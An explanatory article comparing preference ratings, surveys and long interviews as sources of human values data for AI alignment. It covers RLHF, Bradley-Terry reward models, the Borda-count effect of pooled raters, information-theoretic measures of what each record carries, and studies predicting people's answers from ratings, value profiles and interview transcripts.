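# Long Interviews, Surveys and Preference Ratings as Sources of Data on Human Values

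## Three ways of asking people what they value

Human values data are records of what people consider important, right or better. Developers collect them to shape or test an AI model's behaviour. They need these data because a language model first learns to predict how a text continues, and predicting well doesn't establish which continuations are good. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a large model with only this first stage of training supplies the name, then continues with fragments of web text about governors and gambling law. A model with further training gives the name and the dates of office, then stops.

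Somebody had to judge that the second answer was better, and almost everybody would agree with that judgement. But people disagree about abortion, religion and how bluntly to speak to someone in distress. A developer that does not ask people for their views relies on the judgement of its own staff.

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Researchers have three main ways of asking people what they value. A preference rating is a person's judgement of model outputs, usually of which of two answers is better. In a survey, everyone answers the same questions by choosing from the same options. A long interview is an open-ended conversation of roughly half an hour or more, in which the follow-up questions depend on the person's answers.

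### One question in three forms

Consider whether an assistant should tell a grieving user an unwelcome truth. A woman writes to a chatbot that her father died of a heart attack on Sunday. He had complained of chest pain the evening before, and she had told him to sleep it off. She asks whether an ambulance would have saved him. The honest answer is that it might well have.

For a preference rating, the model writes two replies. The frank one tells her that early treatment often saves people, that nobody can know whether it would have saved him, and that she acted on what she knew that evening. The comforting one tells her that nothing she did could have changed the outcome. A rater reads both and picks the frank one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual record consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Some developers also ask how strongly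 the rater prefers one reply, on a scale of five or eight points, but according to Lambert they commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training.

The rating doesn't include the rater's reason. She may have picked the frank reply because it was true, because it was longer, or because the other one sounded glib. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on several models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, but we can't tell from the record whether that was because of the name or the caution.

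A survey would turn the question into a statement, such as "An AI assistant should tell a grieving person the truth even when it is painful", with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If a respondent marks "agree", the answer is recorded as a 4, usually next to their age, education and region. Because everyone answers the same item, a researcher can count the answers and compare older and younger respondents. But the survey doesn't record what each respondent had in mind, which might be a medical diagnosis for one person and a dead husband's debts for another.

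A long interview can spend ten minutes on this question. The participant begins with the same "yes, tell the truth". The interviewer asks why, and she describes a hospital that told her family her brother had died instantly. Two years later an inquest showed that this was false, and she found the lie harder to forgive than the truth. The interviewer then asks whether the assistant should bring up such facts unasked. She says it should do so only if the person asks, and even then it should check whether the person wants the full answer that night. When the interviewer asks about a user who seems likely to hurt herself, she hesitates, then says that comfort comes first, as long as the assistant says nothing false.

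At an ordinary speaking pace, this makes a transcript of about 1,500 words. It contains a judgement, the episode behind it, two conditions and a hesitation. It contains no number that a researcher could compare with another participant's, and another participant would have been asked different follow-up questions. A person or a model has to read the transcript and interpret it. Until recently, a person also had to conduct the interview. AI interviewers, which are language models that ask the questions and choose the follow-ups, now make it possible to interview thousands of people.

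### What developers do with the records

Preference ratings are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu and colleagues describe in three stages. Developers first train a model on good example answers so that it follows instructions. They then collect raters' comparisons of replies and use them to fit a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number for the reply's quality. Finally, the first model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the first model close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments and training could otherwise drift towards replies that score well because of the reward model's mistakes.

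Comparisons suit this purpose because most people can tell which of two condolences is better far more easily than they can write a perfect one. RLHF is now only part of this later training. Lambert places it between instruction training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Many developers also have another language model make the comparisons, so whose values count depends on the instructions given to that model.

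To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually rely on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and two replies A and B, with r for the score, it gives the probability that a rater prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A)\, -\, r(x,B))}}$$

If the two replies have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores one point more than B, it predicts that 73 per cent of judgements will favour A, and a gap of three points gives 95 per cent. Training starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both would not change them. A reward model of this kind can therefore rank the replies to the bereaved daughter, but its scores don't show whether either reply is good enough.

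The formula rests on four assumptions, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists and warns often fail in practice. The first is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The second is that a single number captures everything that matters about a reply, so candour and kindness are measured on one scale. The third is that the odds of a rater preferring one reply to another depend only on the difference between the two replies' scores. The fourth is that it makes no difference who the rater is.

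The last of these matters most for data on values. Suppose that 73 of 100 raters pick the frank reply. The formula fits a gap of one point, whether all 100 were torn but leaned towards frankness, or 73 always want frankness and 27 never do. The frank reply then gets the higher score for every user, including the 27 in the second case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as a problem of social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's wishes into one decision. On that account, the pooled score reflects a rule for combining raters, which follows from who took part and how the developer fitted the model, rather than a neutral "human preference". Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

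Developers use surveys mainly as benchmarks. They compare a model's answers with the distribution of human answers, meaning the share of respondents who chose each option. Suppose that 30 per cent of a national sample strongly agree with the statement about grieving people, 40 per cent agree, 15 per cent are neutral, 10 per cent disagree and 5 per cent strongly disagree. A developer puts the same item to a model many times, and the model strongly agrees in 80 per cent of its answers, agrees in 15 per cent and is neutral in 5 per cent. Half of the model's answers would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes OpinionQA, a benchmark that compares a model with demographic groups in this way.

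Interviews have no single standard use. Developers can distil transcripts into written principles and have a model judge replies by them. This produces training comparisons without a human rating each one. They can also give a reward model the transcript or a summary as context, so that the score depends on the person as well as the prompt and reply, which removes the assumption that all raters are alike. Or they can have a language model read what one participant said and answer new questions as that participant would, a simulation that some papers call a digital twin.

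### A choice and the reason behind it

A preference here means a ranking of options, such as one reply over another. A value is the reason behind the ranking, and it also applies to new cases. Researchers often conflate the two. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on the subject. Most of the papers never define values and instead use preferences as a substitute.

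Hegemann and colleagues describe how an assistant can go wrong when it infers a person's values from past choices. A university teacher has an assistant that handles his correspondence. He has always refused thesis extensions because consistency matters to him. When a student asks for one after a family emergency, the assistant, which has all the precedents, sends a polite refusal. The teacher would have said yes, because in a case this severe he puts care for the student above the rule. The assistant read his past choices correctly, but none of them involved an emergency.

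Researchers must also decide how to write a value down. Building on the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone who picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something she cherishes. On this definition, "honesty" is too coarse a label. One person who claims it attends to how strong her evidence is, another to whether the listener could misread her, and a third to whether the words feel true to herself. In the case of the bereaved daughter, the first would stress that nobody can know whether the father would have lived, and the second would take care that "it might have helped"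 did not sound like blame.

Many researchers nevertheless hold that choices are evidence enough. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that an observer can learn a person's goals from their actions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes it a principle that human behaviour is "the ultimate source of information about human preferences". He argues that people cannot fully articulate what they value, so a machine should stay uncertain about it and keep learning from what they do. This view does not require people to choose perfectly. In the standard model of noisy choice, people sometimes pick the worse option, but less often as the stakes rise. With two options, the model reduces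 to the Bradley-Terry formula. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) grants that behaviour has the practical merits of being accessible and well studied.

Interviews may also mislead researchers about why people hold their values. Some psychologists deny that the reasons people give are what moved them. The participant with the inquest story, for example, may have preferred frankness all her life and only later used the story to explain it.

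*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues the opposing case at length. It describes a decision as three steps. People judge the options under separate concepts such as honesty and kindness, weigh those judgements against each other where they can, and then choose. A record of the choice captures only the last step, which gives a model little basis for extending the choice to a new case in a way the person would endorse. As for reasons given after the fact, Tan and colleagues reply that a reason can justify an action without having caused it, and that a system meant to act on people's behalf should look for the justification.

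Gabriel adds two practical objections. Many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour, and people's choices cover only the situations they meet, which leaves out rare ones, such as emergencies, where a mistake may matter most. He also objects on moral grounds that people want things that harm themselves or others, and that people who have had little learn to want little. These moral objections also apply to interviews, although an interviewer can ask whether someone has given up on something. All three sources record what people value, and people can be wrong about what is right.

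Much of this dispute is about whether the comparisons given to raters are varied enough. If raters choose frankness when the user asked for it and reticence when she did not, a reward model trained on their choices can learn that condition even if nobody states it. Choices can therefore contain information about people's reasons, provided that the comparisons vary the features those reasons depend on. Russell's principle does not exclude interviews either, since talking is also something people do. Experiments could resolve part of the remaining disagreement by testing which record best predicts a person's judgement in a case that nobody put to her.

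### Standards of comparison

A record's information content is how much it reduces uncertainty about what someone would say or choose elsewhere. This depends on what is being predicted. The ten minutes about the hospital might help a great deal in predicting how the participant would rate a doctor's letter, but hardly at all in predicting her views on immigration. Information content also depends on the model making the prediction, because a longer transcript doesn't help a model that can't use it. Researchers measure it as the drop in a given model's prediction error.

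All three methods take money and participants' time, and participants give up some privacy. The amounts depend on whether one counts per record, per person or per correct prediction, and a source that requires little per record can require a lot per correct prediction. On a finite budget, more effort on each judgement leaves fewer judgements, a trade-off that Casper and colleagues regard as inherent in collecting feedback.

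Representativeness is how closely the participants resemble the population that the results are meant to describe, such as the adults of a country, the users of a product or everyone a model affects. A large sample does not guarantee it, because people who choose to take part may differ from those who don't. Representativeness is also independent of information content, so interviews with five volunteers can be very detailed without representing the wider population.

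Any comparison of predictions also needs test-retest agreement, which is how often people give the same answer when a researcher repeats the question later. Suppose a participant answers 100 survey items, then answers them again two weeks later and gives the same answer to 80. A simulation that matches 60 of her first answers has an accuracy of 60 per cent, or 75 per cent when measured against her own 80 matches. The 75 per cent figure is fairer when people change their answers, and many papers report only that one.

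People's agreement with their own earlier answers is a benchmark for a model's accuracy, but a model can exceed it. If someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten, her answers on two occasions will match 82 per cent of the time, while a model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90 per cent of the time. Low agreement can mean that she answered carelessly or that she reconsidered. An interview gives people an occasion to reconsider, so it may change the answers that a researcher hopes to predict from it.

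## How much information a rating, a survey answer and a transcript carry

Information theory measures, in bits, how far a record narrows the possibilities. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. A rater who picks one of two replies therefore gives at most one bit, and a respondent who picks one of k survey options gives at most log₂(k) bits. For the five-option statement about grieving people, the maximum is 2.32 bits.

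Answers carry less information than this when some options are more popular than others. If a developer already knows that 73 of 100 raters pick the frank reply, one more rater's choice adds 0.84 bits on average. In the national sample where 30 per cent strongly agreed and 40 per cent agreed, one respondent's answer adds 2.01 bits. A full ranking of four replies can carry more, up to 4.58 bits, because there are 24 ways to order them. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes comparisons as easy to collect but low in information, and rankings as more informative for similar effort.

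### What noise costs

Raters also make mistakes. Suppose a rater has a settled preference between two replies, with either direction equally likely, and her recorded choice matches it 75 per cent of the time. In the other cases she misread a reply or was tired. The information that her choice carries about her preference is

$$1 - H(0.75), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A rating that matches the rater's preference 75 per cent of the time carries about 0.19 bits, since H(0.75) is 0.81. The loss is this large because a coin toss would match her preference half the time. At 90 per cent reliability, the rating would carry 0.53 bits, nearly three times as much. A developer could reach 90 per cent by asking her five times and taking the majority answer, provided that her mistakes were independent.

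These reliabilities are realistic. Casper and colleagues cite three RLHF projects in which raters agreed with each other, or with the researchers, in 63 to 77 per cent of cases. If all the disagreement came from random mistakes about a shared preference, each person would match that preference 75 to 87 per cent of the time, and a rating would carry between 0.20 and 0.44 bits. But some of the disagreement probably comes from people wanting different things, in which case raters report their own preferences more reliably than this calculation implies. The method in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates each worker's reliability together with the rewards. If such a method assumes one reward for everybody, it will underestimate the reliability of careful raters with unusual values.

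Survey answers are noisy too. If a respondent marks her settled option 80 per cent of the time and her errors fall evenly on the other four, a five-option answer carries at most 1.2 bits, about as much as six of the 75 per cent ratings. However, that information is about the survey statement and may be of little help in predicting which of two actual condolences she would choose.

### Usable information

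A transcript has no such limit. Even at five bits per word, the 1,500-word conversation about the hospital would hold 7,500 bits. Most of them describe the brother, the inquest and the participant's way of speaking. Another participant might state the same two conditions in 50 words, and a third might talk for an hour about hospital parking. A transcript's word count therefore doesn't measure how much information it carries about values.

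Relevant text can be useless to a particular reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Claude Shannon's classical measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but somebody without that power learns nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore define predictive V-information, or usable information, relative to a set of models, V, that the predictor can use.

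Let X be a question, Y a person's answer to it, and R some data about the person, such as a transcript or a list of past ratings. In the version that Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) use in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, the usable information in R is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R, X)$$

Each term on the right is the lowest average log loss that any model in V can reach, first without R and then with it:

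$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R, X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r,x](y)\right]$$

Log loss is the penalty for giving the true answer a low probability. A model that gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.32 bits. The loss rises to 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 3.32 bits at 0.1. Unlike accuracy, log loss is lower when a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

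If V contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to Shannon's. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that for real models of limited size, usable information is smaller than Shannon information. Processing can increase usable information. Decrypting the messages, for example, adds no Shannon information but lets a reader use the text. Similarly, a two-line summary of the hospital story might help a small model more than the full transcript would, even though everything in the summary is also in the transcript.

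Researchers estimate usable information by training the same model twice. Sorensen and colleagues did this in five steps:

1. They split the raters into two halves, one for training and one for testing, so that the model never trained on the people it would be tested on.
2. They split each person's ratings into some that would serve as data about the person and some that the model had to predict.
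3. They trained one copy of a language model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, to predict the second group of ratings from the question and the data about the person.
4. They trained another copy to predict the same ratings from the question alone.
5. They measured the average log loss of both copies on the test raters and subtracted one from the other.

Suppose the copy without personal data gives a probability of 0.6 to the reply the rater chose. The copy given data about her raises this to 0.8 in three cases out of four, but in the fourth it predicts the wrong reply and gives the chosen one only 0.4. With the data, the prediction improves by 0.42 bits in each of the first three cases and worsens by 0.58 bits in the fourth, an average gain of 0.17 bits per rating.

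In theory the result can't be negative, because a model in V can always ignore R. But an estimate from a small dataset can be, because the model may learn accidental patterns from the training raters that don't hold for new people. Xu and colleagues prove that the likely error shrinks as the sample grows. For typical families of models, it shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many records.

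### Past ratings, value profiles and demographics

Sorensen and colleagues used six datasets to compare three kinds of data about a rater: past ratings, demographics such as age and political affiliation, and a value profile, which is a short text describing the values that explain the rater's judgements. A language model wrote each profile from some of that rater's ratings.

| Dataset | Judgement | Options | Raters | Ratings |
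|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Opinions in the United States | 2–6 | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Whether a text is hate speech | 2 | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 3 | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether an action is moral | 3 | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | Opinions in the United Kingdom | 7 | 259 | 3,100 |
| PRISM | Preferred chatbot reply | 2 | 1,400 | 8,000 |

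The last two are too small for firm conclusions. PRISM, the only one of the six in which people chose between chatbot replies, supplied fewer than six choices per person. ValuePrism is large, but Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in it as a separate rater, so its "raters" are not people.

Past ratings gave the most usable information, followed by value profiles and then demographics. Past ratings significantly improved predictions on all four large datasets, as did profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Profiles written by two smaller models helped on three of the datasets but not on DICES. The Gemini profiles kept over 70 per cent of the usable information in the ratings they were based on. For example, if a person's past ratings cut the log loss by 0.20 bits, her profile alone would cut it by more than 0.14 bits.

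Demographics usually added little, and most of the gains were not statistically significant. The exception was OpinionQA, where demographics predicted answers better than the profiles did, mainly because of political affiliation. This is unsurprising, since many of OpinionQA's survey questions are political. One question about party can help a lot in predicting political opinions, but a few examples of a person's earlier judgements are much more useful for predicting toxicity ratings. Combining demographics with profiles generally gave the best predictions.

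Sorensen and colleagues then tested how many profiles they needed to predict the ratings. An algorithm started from 100 candidate profiles, picked two, four or eight, and assigned each rater to the one that best predicted her known ratings. When all raters shared two profiles, the model kept 60 per cent of the usable information on DICES and 51 per cent on OpinionQA. With eight, it did about as well as when each person had her own. On DICES, the two profiles differed mainly in how easily a rater took offence, and grouping raters this way predicted their answers better than grouping them by country. The groups on OpinionQA largely matched the divide between liberals and conservatives, although the algorithm had no access to demographics. Clustering worked less well on Hatespeech-Kumar and ValuePrism, where it kept more than 20 per cent of the information. Either opinion in those datasets is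 more varied, or the algorithm missed the right groups.

These results don't show that ratings carry more information than interviews. The profiles were made from ratings, so they could lose some of what people had expressed in those ratings but could not add to it. An interviewer might have learned about the brother's death and the inquest, which no number of toxicity labels would reveal. Sorensen and colleagues suggest interviews as a better source of profiles, partly because people could then choose what to disclose. They also warn that several sets of values can fit the same ratings, in which case the profile is partly a guess. The test also favoured past ratings because the model had to predict more judgements of the same kind. Researchers who use long interviews to predict people's answers can test whether a conversation helps predict answers to other kinds of question.

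### What more comparisons leave out

More comparisons reduce random error, but they can't supply information that the format doesn't record, such as how much a choice matters to the person who makes it. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two improvements to a model's replies: correcting an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice. Almost every rater would choose the improved reply in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry formula would treat the improvements as equally large. The comparisons wouldn't help a developer who can make only one of the improvements decide which to make. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons, however many, can always find the model the developer would prefer.

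The formula estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose. This works when two replies are close, but fails when the difference is easy to see but unimportant, as with the spelling mistake. The formula also requires several answers about the same pair, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically have only one.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay for the better reply. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that each pair took 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices. Part of that advantage is expected, because the first model was trained on the same kind of label used in the test. The raters also didn't pay anything. Because Whitfill and Slocum rescaled each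 rater's amounts to a common spread, the data can't show whether one rater cares more about everything than another.

Comparisons also leave out a person's reasons. A model can infer some of them if the comparisons vary the right features, but this takes many answers. Suppose ten features of a reply might matter to the rater, such as its length, its candour or whether it mentions a doctor, and each either matters or doesn't. That makes 1,024 possible combinations, or ten bits. At 0.19 bits per rating, a developer would need at least 53 comparisons from that rater, even with a perfect choice of pairs. In conversation, she might say that she cares only about candour. Casper and colleagues agree that people can convey much more per judgement in language, but add that imprecise speech and cultural differences make it hard to turn what people say into a reward model.

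Anonymous comparisons also hide the source of disagreement. Imagine that exactly half of all raters choose the frank reply. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that this record fits three very different populations:

- Everyone wavers, and would choose differently on another day.
- Half firmly want frankness and half firmly want comfort.
- Nobody prefers either reply, but the form required a choice, so people picked at random.

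A developer might respond to the first population by averaging the answers, to the second by adapting the model to each user, and to the third by writing better replies. Collecting more anonymous choices would not help the developer tell which population it has, because all three produce the same record.

Two changes to the rating form can distinguish firm disagreement from wavering and indifference. If a developer shows some raters the same pair twice, those with firm preferences will repeat their choices, while the others will change theirs half the time. An option to abstain then separates raters who waver from those with no preference. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data they had built to match their theory. A real rater, however, may remember her first answer and repeat it, which would make her preference look firmer than it is.

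Rankings can also record differences in preference that pairwise vote counts miss. Suppose one rater orders three replies B, A, C and another orders them C, A, B. Each reply wins one vote and loses one against each of the others. The counts would be the same if the raters had chosen A, B, C and C, B, A, even though both would then have put B in the middle instead of A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices from mixed raters can't identify the underlying distribution of preferences, and that identifying it takes rankings of at least three replies.

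### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

When raters differ, training still produces one score per reply. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what instructions she had and whether she was tired. They prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. Here, a reply's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another reply from the set.

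Training adjusts the scores until the formula predicts as many wins for each reply against the others as were recorded. The proof uses this stopping condition, which depends only on each reply's total number of wins. A reply with more wins therefore ends up with a higher score, regardless of who preferred it or how strongly.

We can apply a numerical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues to ten raters and three replies to the bereaved daughter. One reply is frank, one is gentle but vague, and one only recommends a counsellor. The first three rows show how much each group of raters values each reply.

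| | Frank | Gentle | Counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Three raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| One rater | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The frank reply beats each of the others by six votes to four. If we count a reply's comparison with itself as a half, the frank reply's Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.57. The gentle reply loses to the frank one but beats the counsellor reply by nine votes to one, so its count is 0.60. The reward model therefore ranks the gentle reply first, even though the frank one has the highest average value and wins a majority against each alternative. Without the counsellor reply in the set, the frank one would have come first. The result depends partly on which replies the developer included.

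*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. This can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose information they need to pay for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also consider it dangerous to count intensity in full, because that would give great influence to people with extreme preferences.

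The theorem assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. Developers have few comparisons per prompt and rely on the model to generalise, so *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* treats the Borda count as a limit that training approaches. If hidden context affects all replies in the same random way, as with carelessness, the Borda count and the average value rank the replies in the same order. The two orders can differ when some replies divide people more than others do, as often happens with questions of value.

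### Modelling the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. The range is narrow for a reply that everyone finds acceptable and wide for one that divides raters. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data so that the prompt no longer revealed which standard applied. Then they scored 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

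An ordinary reward model ranked the harmful reply higher in 25 per cent of the pairs. The best version of the new model did so in 13 per cent when the researchers judged each reply by the bottom of its range, though its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 per cent. When they used the average of the range instead, the new model ranked the harmful reply higher in 32 per cent of the pairs, which was worse than the ordinary model. The gain therefore came from caution about divisive replies. The experiment mixed two labelling standards, and some of the labels were machine-made, so it is weaker evidence about people who hold different values.

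Comparisons don't fully determine these ranges. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that if all the average scores and all the spreads double, every predicted choice stays the same. Adding two absolute judgements of each reply, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent, fixes the scale. Developers can also ask several people about the same pair. According to *Judging with Confidence* (2025), the share of raters who choose a reply is an unbiased estimate of the share in the population they come from. With ten raters and a true share of 73 per cent, the typical error is 14 percentage points, and with 100 raters it is about 4. But the share shows only how many people disagree, and developers who want a model to serve individual users also need to know which people disagree.

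If a developer records which person made each choice, the reward model can learn separate scores for each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on an approach called LoRe, in which a model learns a small set of basic reward functions from everybody's comparisons and then describes each person by how much weight they give to each function. One function might reward candour and another warmth. For a new user, the model has to learn only those few weights, which takes very few comparisons. Past ratings also worked well in experiments by Sorensen and colleagues, which suggests that recording the rater's identity is worthwhile. Other researchers have measured how many such comparisons a message of dialogue can replace.

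Personal scores do much to keep different raters' preferences separate, since the 27 people who always want comfort no longer share a score with the 73 who want frankness. But the scores still can't be compared between people. Two raters who always choose the frank reply will get similar scores for it, even if one would be mildly annoyed by the comforting reply and the other would find it hard to forgive, like the woman whose family learned the truth from an inquest.

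## Predicting the same people's answers from interviews and from surveys

Sorensen and colleagues had ratings and demographics but no interviews. Comparing interviews with surveys requires both from the same people, plus answers to other questions that can't be read directly from either. Park, Zou and colleagues collected all three from 1,052 adults in the United States for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They first reported results in 2024, using the language model GPT-4o, and reworked the analysis in autumn 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5. The figures below come from the later version unless stated otherwise.

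### How the study worked

Each participant first talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer. The interviewer followed the script of the American Voices Project, an interview study of how Americans live, and added an average of 82 follow-up questions. The script begins with a request for the person's life story, then covers family, work, health, money, religion, politics and dealings with the police. Participants spoke an average of 6,491 words each.

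The participants then answered 44 questions about their personality and the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also played five games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could measure how closely each person's two sets of responses agreed.

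To simulate a person, Park and colleagues gave the model one of five descriptions of her and asked it to predict her answers:

- her political ideology, party, race, sex and age
- a short paragraph she had written about herself
- the transcript of her interview
- her answers to the other survey questions
- the transcript and the survey answers together

When the description included survey answers, the researchers removed the questions they were about to ask, up to four at a time, so that the model could not copy the answers. For personality, they removed every question about the trait they wanted to predict.

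The researchers checked the interviews differently because the script repeats some survey questions almost word for word. Both include a question about whether the participant's mother worked for pay for at least a year, for example. The researchers used a language model to compare all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions, checked the pairs it flagged, and hired a coder to judge a sample of 500 pairs. They dropped 27 survey questions, mostly about the backgrounds of participants and their parents, which left 150. With all 177 questions, the interview simulations would have scored 72.4 per cent instead of 69.4.

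### Accuracy on the General Social Survey

| What the model read | Correct answers | Out of 150 questions | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 91 | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 90 | none |
| Interview | 69.4% | 104 | 47% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 104 | 46% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 109 | 65% |
| Retest after two weeks | 79.5% | 119 | 100% |

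Someone who ignored all differences between people and always picked the sample's most common answer would be right 59.3 per cent of the time. The demographic simulations were barely better than that. The last column treats the 19.1 points between demographics and the retest as the room for improvement. The interview gained 9.0 of those points, the survey answers 8.9 and the two together 12.4. (The percentages come from unrounded figures.)

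Interviews and surveys therefore tied on this measure. They also seem to have given the model much of the same information, since the gain from combining them is well short of the sum of their separate gains. That sum overstates the possible gain, though, because it counts twice any question the model could answer from either record alone.

The tie depends on which answers the model has to match. When Park and colleagues scored the same predictions against the answers people gave two weeks later, the interview simulations were right 68.5 per cent of the time and the survey simulations 67.7 per cent, a small but statistically clear lead. A likely reason is that answers to one questionnaire share influences particular to that occasion, such as the respondent's mood or how she read the scales. These help predict her other answers to that questionnaire more than her answers two weeks later. The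 comparison with later answers matters more to a developer interested in lasting values.

Accuracy counts only whether the model's first choice was right. For 200 participants, the researchers also asked the model for the probability of each answer and measured the squared error. Compared with a forecast that gave everyone the sample's overall distribution of answers, demographics reduced the error by 3 per cent, the interview by 21 per cent, and the interview and survey together by 28 per cent. These figures are closer to measuring usable information than the accuracy figures are, but there is no result for the survey alone.

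The personality questions measure five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each person, Park and colleagues correlated the five predicted scores with the five real ones, which measures how well the model predicted which of that person's traits were high and which were low. The average correlation was 0.73 when the model was given demographics, 0.83 with the interview, 0.82 with survey answers and 0.86 with both the interview and survey answers. People's own scores had an average correlation of 0.95 on retest.

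Survey answers predicted the actual level of each trait more accurately. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average error was 0.49, compared with 0.57 for the interview and 0.65 for demographics. The interview simulations exaggerated the difference between a person's high and low traits. The survey data showed how the person used the same answer scale for other traits, which probably helped the survey simulations avoid this.

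### What the model took from the transcripts

When the researchers removed a random 80 per cent of each two-hour interview's transcript, prediction accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, so the remaining fifth kept about three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. That fifth was sampled from the whole conversation, so the test doesn't show that stopping the interview after 24 minutes would work as well. At that point, the participant would still have been talking about their life story and family.

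In another test, a language model turned each transcript into bullet points that kept the facts and dropped the participant's way of speaking. Accuracy was 68.7 per cent, so the model was relying mainly on what people had said and very little on their style. The self-written paragraphs were useless because of their content as well as their length. People had filled them with the kind of thing they would tell a stranger, such as where they lived and that they liked sport.

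Park and colleagues identify two ways a transcript helps. The first is retrieval, where the transcript already contains the answer, even though the interviewer asked about something else. A participant who says, while discussing her health, that she is too ill to work has also answered a question about employment. The second is inference. One participant said he tended to go with credit unions because he didn't trust banks "with the way banks have been going lately", and the model could use this to estimate his confidence in banks and financial institutions. Other inferences are much looser, such as predicting a view on the death penalty from a remark about being very liberal.

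To see how often interviewees stated or implied their survey answers, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 transcripts and look for the answers to the 150 questions. On average, interviewees stated 10.5 per cent of the answers, about 16 of the 150, and implied another 31 per cent. The same model also made the predictions, so it may have missed the same things in both tasks. Even on questions where it found neither a statement nor a clear implication, the interview simulations were about 5 points more accurate than the demographic ones.

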